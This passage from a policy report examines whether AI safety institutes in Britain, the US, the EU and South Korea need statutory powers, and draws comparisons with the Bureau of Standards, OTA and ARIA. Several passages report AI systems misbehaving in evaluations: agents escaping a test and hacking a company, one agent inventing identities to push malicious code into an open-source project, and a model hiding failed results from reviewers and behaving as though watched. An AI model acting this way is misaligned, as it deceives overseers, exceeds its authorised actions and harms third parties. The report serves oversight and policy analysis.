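| FRONTIER Act, revised by Representative Lori Trahan | new regulator and evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, by Senator Adam Schiff | new regulator; developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | new regulator; government evaluators inside AI companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

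All three December proposals would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which also houses the institute. The regulator could take over the institute's staff, or it could duplicate the institute's work and raise doubts about whether the department needed both. Testing would have a firmer legal basis under the regulator than it does now, even if the institute disappeared.

### Britain's promise of 2024

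In its June 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, repeated the aim in vaguer terms and did not name a bill.

The government was more specific in a reply to a parliamentary committee. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the government agreed that Britain needed a law on AI and promised to publish proposals for consultation shortly. It also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. So even if the government had kept this promise in full, the institute might have gained legal protection without any right to demand access to a model.

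By summer 2026 ministers were committing to less. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament on 8 July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). That month OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In a letter to a different committee later that month, Narayan (2026) wrote only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

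Parliament's committees have been more impatient. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for immediate action and complained that no single body co-ordinates the regulation of AI. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier models. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to access models, make developers report incidents or stop a release.

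When Burnham warned about AI on 30 November, his office promised to pass a cyber security bill. It would toughen the rules for essential services such as hospitals and power companies, extend them to data centres and require firms to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The announcement included no bill for AI developers. Burnham may prefer to wait for the Manchester Compact, the agreement he wants from the G20 in 2027. An international agreement would suit the problem better than a British law because most of the companies are foreign, but the prospect of one also gives ministers a reason to put off a law for another year.

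### Europe and South Korea

South Korea and the European Union have both passed AI laws, but the laws affect the bodies that test AI differently. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows but does not require the science minister to run an AI safety institute, so the institute's legal basis is weak. The act also lists the institute's research tasks. The ministry enforces the act's rules for developers, while the institute only advises and does research.

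The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which created it by its own decision in January 2024. The AI Act, adopted later that year, gives the Commission power over developers of general-purpose models, and the Office does most of the work of supervising them. The Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, including its source code if necessary. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

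| Body | Legal basis | Power to demand access to a model |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | none of its own | no |
| US institute | none of its own | no |
| South Korea's institute | the AI Basic Act permits the minister to run one | no |
| EU AI Office | a Commission decision; its powers come from the AI Act | yes, mainly for models on the European market |

EU law protects the supervision of AI developers better than it protects the AI Office itself. The Commission could reorganise the Office at any time, but it would still have a duty to supervise developers and would need staff to do it. In Britain and the United States, no law would require anyone to take over the tests if the country's institute closed.

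The EU AI Office's powers apply mainly once a company has put a model on the European market, and they include no general right to test every model before its release. A voluntary agreement can therefore let the UK institute see a model earlier than the Office does, as long as the developer keeps to it.

### How a voluntary agreement works

Under a voluntary testing agreement, a developer lets an institute use a nearly finished model, usually on the developer's own computers. The institute runs its tests and tells the developer what it found. The developer decides whether to fix any problems, delay the release or go ahead anyway. Narayan told Parliament in July that the UK institute was getting early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

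Good tests require more access than an ordinary customer has. In late July 2026 the institute measured how well Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could carry out cyber attacks. To see the models' full abilities, it gave them internet access and turned off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. Customers normally can't turn these filters off. A developer that stopped co-operating could therefore weaken the institute's tests even after releasing the model to the public.

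The July tests also showed that access carries risks for people outside the institute. eWeek reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, and that Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented online identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no harm to anyone. The finding was useful, but it also gives cautious developers a reason to ask how safely the institute can handle their next models.

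The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said voluntary co-operation does not guarantee that the institute will get a company's next model before release, hear about incidents inside the company, or have its safety assessment acted on if it differs from the company's. The committee's concern about access came true in September 2026, though the White House made the decision to restrict it.

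### Seventeen days without early access

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Sean Cairncross, who heads that office, is one of the two White House officials whom the commerce secretary had reportedly invited to help manage the US institute.

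The stated aim was to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. An unnamed senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". If a new model can find unknown flaws in software, the government that learns of them first does have more time to protect its own networks. But excluding the institute of Britain, a close ally, also left fewer skilled people looking for those flaws.

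Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. It described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to widen access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The White House's message was formally a request, but Anthropic had good reason to comply because the US government had blocked it earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

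A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access to Anthropic's new model. Bloomberg describes the institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, but more funding could not have secured access to the model.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its decision, so American developers could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with the administration (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions, so the reason is unclear. The reversal came two days after Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents, which suggests the administration was becoming more willing to support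 safety measures in general. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal "a big win for the UK" but expected a fight over Britain's plans to push for international regulation.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count 17 days without access. That is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was probably longer, because the White House must have made its request before Politico learned of it, and Anthropic had already withheld a model by then.

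The interruption lasted only seventeen days, and the institute lost no staff or money over it. How easily it happened matters more than its length. A foreign government stopped a central part of the institute's work with a request to two companies, and the British government could not order them to refuse. The older programmes offer no close parallel, because they built their own machines and needed nobody's permission to study them.

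Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, think the institute should rely less on early access. They suggest that it help British firms that test AI to set common standards, which would require ministers to widen its mandate. They also suggest that it do more research on subjects such as how to verify and trace what AI agents do. Both kinds of work would continue even if American companies withdrew. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching the institute's technical staff.

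If developers refuse access, the institute can still test models whose weights are public without asking the developer, as the US institute did with GLM-5.2. The business committee notes that Chinese companies are releasing more such models. But the best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest American models, so an institute that tested only these would usually learn about a new danger late.

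### What tests before release cannot reach

On 29 November 2026, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about a danger that begins before any model is ready for testing. In the letter, quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), they said that nobody knows how to make sure a model always behaves as its developers intend, and that AI companies are using AI to build their next models. AI systems could therefore take over more of the work while people become less able to monitor it.

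The Straits Times attributes to the letter the remark that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". But in the transcript Byrne published, the remark is Burnham's own, made between two quotations from the letter. The directors called it "highly uncertain" how far the trend would go.

Faisal's account includes the companies' own figures on how much work AI already does for them. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. An institute that sees only finished models could not have measured either figure.

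Tests of finished models are also becoming harder to interpret. When the UK institute evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model hid failed results from reviewers, and in 85 per cent of runs it suspected it was being tested. A model may behave better when it suspects a test. Evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, including inside the company that made it, would help to show whether this happens.

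For these reasons, politicians in both countries have begun to ask for access to the labs themselves. Burnham told MPs that independent experts should check how developers manage risks and might be "embedded within the AI labs". The American SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators in the labs. Developers may be less willing to allow this than to share a finished model, because the evaluators would see how the company trains its systems. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, reminded Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report.

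### The argument for a law and the objections to it

Supporters of a statutory basis disagree about how much the law should include. The campaign group ControlAI wants the most. In its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments*, it asks Congress to turn the US institute into a permanent, independent regulator outside the Commerce Department, with power to enforce safety standards. It has proposed something similar for the UK institute in a British briefing.

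The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends an independent technical body that is not a regulator. The think tank fears that enforcement powers would threaten the UK institute's reputation as trusted and independent. The argument is reasonable, since a company will probably show more to testers who cannot fine it. But trust was not enough to secure access in September 2026, when Anthropic withheld the model even though it does not seem to have stopped trusting the UK institute.

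Critics worry that legislation would fix in law things that nobody understands yet. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a proposed federal framework that would have given the US institute new work. Evaluators had no agreed way to measure self-improvement, loss of control or even the ability to help with cyber attacks and weapons. The proposal attached legal duties to "severe risk" without defining the term, and left the institute to develop the measurement methods later with the firms it would be measuring. In Britain, *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), also describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are.

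Obernolte's bill, for example, would set a legal limit on the number of technical experts, although its sponsor conceded that nobody knew the right number. If the limit proved too low, the institute would have to wait for Congress to change it, and Congress is slow. Even ICOT's speed target, which was not set in law, was hard to question.

Legislation can also tie an institute to other political disputes. In June, Obernolte and Trahan were working on a broader draft that combined a legal basis for the institute with a ban on many state AI laws. A member of Congress who supported the institute but wanted to keep the state laws would have had to choose between them. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that the ban in such a package could take effect quickly while the federal rules took years to develop, leaving people without protection from either the banned state laws or the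 federal rules in the meantime.

But the fear of politicisation is weaker than it seems, because both institutes are already exposed to politics. The president's officials removed one American director after four days and reportedly stopped the publication of test results. If a law had protected the director's post and required publication, Congress would have had to debate such changes in public. The unanimous committee vote in June also suggests that the institute is less divisive on its own than as part of a package.

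Many of the objections apply much less to short laws than to detailed ones. The Tony Blair Institute wants Parliament to leave technical matters, such as thresholds and test methods, to be settled later. On that model, an act could require the government to keep an institute, publish at least a summary of its results and explain any change to its tasks, while leaving the choice of tests to its staff. Officials could then no longer silence the institute with a private instruction, although Congress could still underfund it, and legislatures sometimes close bodies they created.

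For the UK institute, a law on access would be harder to write. Parliament could require developers to submit a model for testing before they sell it in Britain, and most companies would probably comply to keep their British customers. But this requirement would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations at the time. The institute most needs to see a powerful new model before anyone in Britain can buy it, and at that stage it would still depend on the developer and the White House for access.

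## Technical bodies that lasted or were closed, and how far the comparison holds

Most of the cases so far are failures, and looking only at failures cannot show what causes them. High staff turnover at a failed programme, for example, proves little if successful programmes had just as much. This section adds three technical bodies for comparison, whose position is closer to that of an AI safety institute. The US National Bureau of Standards survived a political attack in 1953. Another political attack closed the US Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, although an act of Congress had created it. Ministers cannot dissolve ARIA, the British research agency, before 2032, but they can stop funding it.

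### A dispute over battery powder

The National Bureau of Standards is now NIST, the parent agency of the US AI safety institute. In 1952 it spent only about 1 per cent of its budget on testing goods, according to NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of the agency's official history. Its tests for the agencies that policed advertising and mail fraud cost just $25,000, or 0.05 per cent of the budget, but its director temporarily lost his job because of them.

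Car batteries of the time were unreliable, and many firms sold powders that were supposed to revive them. The bureau had been testing these powders since the 1920s and thought them useless, as Martin (2025) recounts in *Political currents*. In the late 1940s Jess Ritchie, a Californian businessman, began selling one called AD-X2. It was a familiar mixture of magnesium and sodium sulphates, but Ritchie had a respected chemist as a consultant and many letters from satisfied customers. More than twenty senators eventually joined the correspondence about testing it, according to Schooley, in *Allen V. Astin*. The bureau compared treated and untreated batteries several times and found no benefit. In February 1953 the Post Office began returning Ritchie's mail to its senders, marked "Fraudulent".

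The new Eisenhower administration had promised to help small businesses. Sinclair Weeks, the commerce secretary, got the Post Office's order suspended within three days. On 4 March his assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, told the bureau to stop giving out information on battery additives. A Commerce official wanted the bureau to burn its circular on them, but settled for having the copies locked away. Three weeks later Sheaffer told the director, Allen Astin, that Weeks wanted his resignation. Weeks told a Senate committee that the bureau's scientists had not been objective enough, "because they discount entirely the play of the market place".

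Astin had no legal protection from dismissal, because the president could remove the director at will. But the law gave the bureau a Visiting Committee of outside scientists, who reviewed its work every year and reported to the secretary. Weeks had promised the Senate an expert inquiry into the bureau, and he also wanted the National Academy of Sciences to investigate the AD-X2 tests. Detlev Bronk, a member of the committee and president of the academy, refused to arrange the academy's investigation unless Astin stayed for the time being. Weeks agreed on 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect. When Weeks later asked the committee to suggest candidates for director, it unanimously recommended Astin.

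Martin adds that the committee was not convinced at first that Astin was a good director and considered using the dispute to replace him. Its members came to support him when they saw that the bureau's independence was at stake. They had influence because Weeks needed a credible inquiry and could not get one without them.

The bureau could defend its battery tests partly because the government badly needed its other work. In the 1952 fiscal year, during the Korean War, 80 per cent of the bureau's money came from the military, according to NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957*. As many as 400 staff threatened to leave, and many of them worked on weapons. The head of weapons research warned that his scientists would accept offers from industry, that his divisions would be "completely impotent in less than a year", and that this would set back the country's guided-missile programme.

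Weeks reinstated Astin in August 1953 and became a strong supporter of the bureau. An academy committee then found the bureau's battery research excellent and AD-X2 without merit. But the Post Office cancelled its fraud order, and the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its first complaint against Ritchie's company in 1956. Many politicians never accepted the science. The chairman of the Senate committee kept telling Astin that the repeat customers "can't be all fools". Customers most likely came back because the instructions on the packet, such as cleaning the terminals and charging slowly, helped worn batteries whether or not the powder did.

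Despite the reinstatement, the bureau lost its four weapons divisions, with about 2,000 staff, to the military that autumn. Physics Today's *NBS Loses Four Divisions* (1953) reported that they had accounted for more than half of its $50 million budget. The dispute was only part of the cause, since the inquiry under Mervin Kelly of Bell Laboratories found that weapons work had grown too large relative to the bureau's other work. The bureau eventually stopped testing commercial products. As far as NIST's historian could determine, nobody ever lifted the ban on its battery publications.

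The organisation survived, but it later dropped the kind of work that had caused the trouble, so the precedent is less reassuring for the US institute than for NIST. Testing companies' products was a tiny part of the bureau's work but is central to the institute's, and NIST could get through another political fight by giving up that testing. The institute's leaders are also in a weaker position than Astin, who had worked at the bureau for more than twenty years. Collin Burns, whom the administration removed after four days in 2026, had no time to win the loyalty that Astin had. A halt on publication can also outlast the quarrel that led to it, as happened with the battery circular.

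### An office with a law but no money

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, largely because it had far fewer scientific advisers than the president. OTA's job was to give early warning of the good and bad effects of new technology. Unlike an AI safety institute, it could not run laboratories or test facilities, so it relied on its own analysts and outside experts. A board with equal numbers of members from each chamber and each party set its policies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, OTA produced about 750 reports and other papers. Its budget for the 1995 fiscal year was $21.3 million, about twice the US institute's present budget even before adjusting for inflation, and it was limited to 143 permanent staff.

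Republicans took control of both chambers of Congress in January 1995 after campaigning on the Contract with America, a programme that included spending cuts. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment to Keep up with Science* describes OTA's closure as part of that programme. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for Congress's own budget, admitted that OTA had "done a good job". But he argued that other agencies did "very much the same thing", naming the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

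Others criticised OTA's work as slow. Some reports took eighteen months or more, and the former chairman of the House science committee later complained that they had too often arrived after Congress had decided. Conservatives also suspected the office of bias, above all because of a study that cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. In one paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan but praised the office's quality controls. OTA's director chose three analysts to review the study, and they commended it, but Heritage considered them hostile to missile defence too.

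Members of both parties defended OTA. Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, answered the charge that it duplicated the work of GAO and the research service by saying that GAO employed auditors and accountants, while the research service was busy with members' questions. Representative Henry Hyde, a Republican, thought that good scientific advice could save far more money than it cost. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in the House, said OTA had concluded that missile defence technology would not work as claimed, and had said so.

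Congress decided narrowly to close the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In June 1995 the House voted 220 to 204 to move OTA's functions to the Library of Congress, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) report *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995). House leaders had cancelled a disputed vote from the night before, AIP also reported. The plan would have kept $15 million and cut 50 of 190 jobs. But the Senate's appropriations committee thought the merger would damage the Library's research service. On 20 July the full Senate voted 54 to 45 against a plan to keep OTA's functions, which would have passed if five senators had switched sides. OTA closed on 29 September, according to its publication *The OTA Legacy*.

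Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which still provides for a director, a board and an advisory council. None of them has had funding since early 1996. In 2004 the House voted 252 to 115 against a proposal to restore some of the lost capacity, according to AIP's *Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004). In 2019 the House approved $6 million to revive the office, but the final budget did not include the money.

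Congress rebuilt technology assessment slowly at GAO. It asked for a trial assessment in 2001, and GAO published 16 assessments between 2002 and April 2020. In 2019 GAO set up a new science and technology office and planned to expand it from 49 staff to as many as 140, almost exactly OTA's old limit. The charge of duplication looks weak in retrospect, because Congress would not have needed to spend two decades building up this work at GAO if GAO had already been doing it in 1995.

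OTA was vulnerable because it depended on Congress for both its money and its customers. Only committee chairs, its own board and its director could start a study, so the new chairs of 1995 inherited work that their opponents had often requested. When the commerce secretary turned against the bureau in 1953, it could seek support from the military, industry and the scientific societies. A law like Jay Obernolte's bill would stop a commerce secretary from closing the US institute, but Congress could still end its funding, as it did with OTA.

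### ARIA's ten years

Britain has tried to protect the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) from government ministers. ARIA funds research that is likely to fail but could be very valuable if it succeeds. The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* lets the responsible minister dissolve ARIA by regulations, which ministers draft under powers from Parliament. But the minister cannot use this power until 24 February 2032, ten years after the act passed. The minister must also consult ARIA first, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations.

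The act also limits political control over ARIA's leaders. The chair appoints the executives, including every chief executive after the first. The minister can block an appointment or remove an executive only on grounds of national security. If the UK institute had these rules, a minister who disliked its findings could not replace its director for that reason.

These protections have large gaps. Under the act, the minister "may" give ARIA money but does not have to. The minister can also remove the chair on any grounds the minister "considers appropriate", and a new chair could choose different executives. Parliament could repeal the act before 2032. ARIA is safe from a quick administrative closure, but it could still lose its budget while continuing to exist in law, as OTA did.

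A copy of the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* would suit the UK institute less well than the original suits ARIA, because of another exception. Ministers can order ARIA to do or stop doing something when they consider it necessary or expedient for national security. The official notes to the act give the example of stopping a particular partnership. Such orders should be rare for an agency that mostly funds civilian science. But the UK institute studies weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control over AI, so a minister could use the same power to direct almost anything it does.

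ARIA's legal protection is also too new to be evidence that such laws work. It will be properly tested if a government wants to spend ARIA's money on something else.

### Promoting an industry and examining one

The programmes of the 1980s are a poor match for AI safety institutes. They had end dates, so the end of a programme was not in itself a failure, and Alvey's opponents only had to let its five years run out. An institute's task continues, because each new frontier model needs new tests. An official who closes an institute has to explain who will do the tests instead.

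The earlier programmes funded the companies they dealt with, so GEC and Plessey had little reason to want the Alvey directorate closed, despite their disputes with it. An AI safety institute looks for faults in companies' products, and a company whose product does badly has a strong reason to attack the tests. Ritchie spent years attacking the National Bureau of Standards' tests of his battery additive. AI companies have far more money and political influence than he had, and some of their products matter to governments' military plans.

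So far the leading AI developers have mostly co-operated. One reason may be that an institute cannot stop a release, so its findings rarely harm them. Ritchie had more to lose, because the Post Office and the Federal Trade Commission could act on the bureau's findings. One senator suggested to Astin, with some justification, that the bureau could "regulate pretty well" through the Post Office's fraud orders. Astin replied that the bureau did not want to be a regulator and was "a fact finding organization".

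An institute will probably make more enemies if governments start to use its results to delay models or punish companies, even if it never becomes a regulator. But some officials will also come to need its work. An institute that tries to avoid all conflict could become as dispensable as Strategic Computing's land vehicle, which had no customer in the army.

AI incidents, such as a model being used to break into a hospital's network, may increase demand for testing. The old programmes had no close equivalent, because a new Japanese computer could alarm ministers but not cause that kind of harm. According to NIST, the bureau's successor, the Soviet satellites launched in 1957, a few years after the AD-X2 affair, eventually helped to increase the bureau's direct funding from Congress. This suggests that alarm can bring money to a technical body that already exists and has a good reputation.

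However, more demand for testing does not guarantee more work for the institute. In June 2026 the White House responded to worries about cyber attacks by giving the main test of cyber-attack capabilities to other agencies. Similarly, Congress did not reopen the Office of Technology Assessment as the internet spread after 1995.

Private evaluators or the AI companies could also take over. The bureau normally declined to test products for the public because private laboratories could often do so, and Packard suggested contracting out OTA's work in 1995. Competition between evaluators could bring faster tests and more varied methods, and a minister who dislikes a private group's findings cannot close it. But the group may depend on the AI companies for access or income. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly noted that members of Congress have to suspect an undisclosed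 agenda when they receive outside advice. Some of the most important tests also require classified information about weapons, which private evaluators have no automatic right to see.

OTA's history suggests that politicians may identify a replacement for a technical body long before the replacement can do the work. When Congress closed OTA, politicians could name several bodies to take over, but GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002, seven years later. A gap that long would be much more serious in a field that changes as fast as AI.

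### How much the cases can prove

The old programmes became well known partly because they disappointed people, and the usual explanations were formed in hindsight, which is a poor way to find causes. DARPA, for example, changed managers constantly in successful projects as well as failed ones, so turnover alone does not explain the failures. Adding the bureau and OTA to the sample helps only a little, since they are famous for political fights. A fair sample would include technical offices that have done testing for decades and that few historians have written about.

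The seven cases in the table below are also too few to separate the causes. A programme can have high or low turnover, stable or changing politics, and good or bad goals, which makes eight combinations, so the table cannot cover them all. One cause can also lead to another. Weeks's dismissal of Astin was a political decision that would have changed the bureau's leadership, and a new manager at DARPA brought new goals. Some outcomes were partly luck, as the vote on OTA shows.

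With those limits in mind, this is how the cases bear on each explanation. The judgments are this report's own.

| Case | Staff turnover | Changed political priorities | Badly set goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | little support: staff rotated, but the machines met the speed target | against: funding rose until the final year | support: a fast machine with few users |
| Alvey | some support: successors forgot the ten-year plan for AI | some support: ministers wanted less industrial research, but had been reluctant from the start | some support: no agreed measure of success |
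| Strategic Computing | some support: plans to combine the research lapsed | some support: Congress made cuts in 1986, but DARPA's managers made the larger changes | support: machine intelligence was out of reach |
| Lisbon Strategy | no evidence | against: governments still agreed on the aims | strong support: nobody was responsible for the main targets |
| Malaysia's corridor, which lasted 26 years | no evidence | no evidence | against, as a cause of early closure: the aim was very broad |
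| Bureau of Standards, which survived | against: the threat of resignations helped to save it | support: a new administration forced out the director | no evidence |
| OTA | no evidence | strong support: a new majority ended its funding | little support: critics called it slow, but closed it mainly to save money |

Staff turnover is the least supported explanation for closure. It damaged the work at Alvey and DARPA, but none of the bodies considered here closed because too many people had left. The threat of losing staff helped the bureau, since the government needed its weapons scientists. Japan's industry ministry had no such reason to keep ICOT open, because ICOT's researchers were on loan. The older cases cannot show whether turnover would hurt an AI safety institute more than it hurt these programmes. It could, because a testing body has little to offer once its best testers have gone.

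Political change explains the attacks on the bureau and OTA well, and it fits the changes to the US institute's tasks since 2025. It is a poor explanation for Japan and Lisbon, where support lasted but the results still disappointed. Eisenhower's officials objected to one of the bureau's findings, while the Congress of 1995 mainly wanted to save money. An institute could therefore satisfy its critics about its findings and still lose support over its cost, or the reverse.

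Badly set goals did the most damage to programmes meant to transform a technology or an economy. They explain little about what happened to the bureau, whose task was fairly clear, or to OTA, which was doing roughly what the law required. This may be a real difference between the two kinds of body. People judge a programme that promotes an industry by whether the industry grows, so the wrong target can make it fail. A body that examines an industry gets into trouble when someone powerful dislikes its findings, even if its goals are well chosen. But the evidence for this claim about examining bodies comes from two American cases, and one of those bodies survived.
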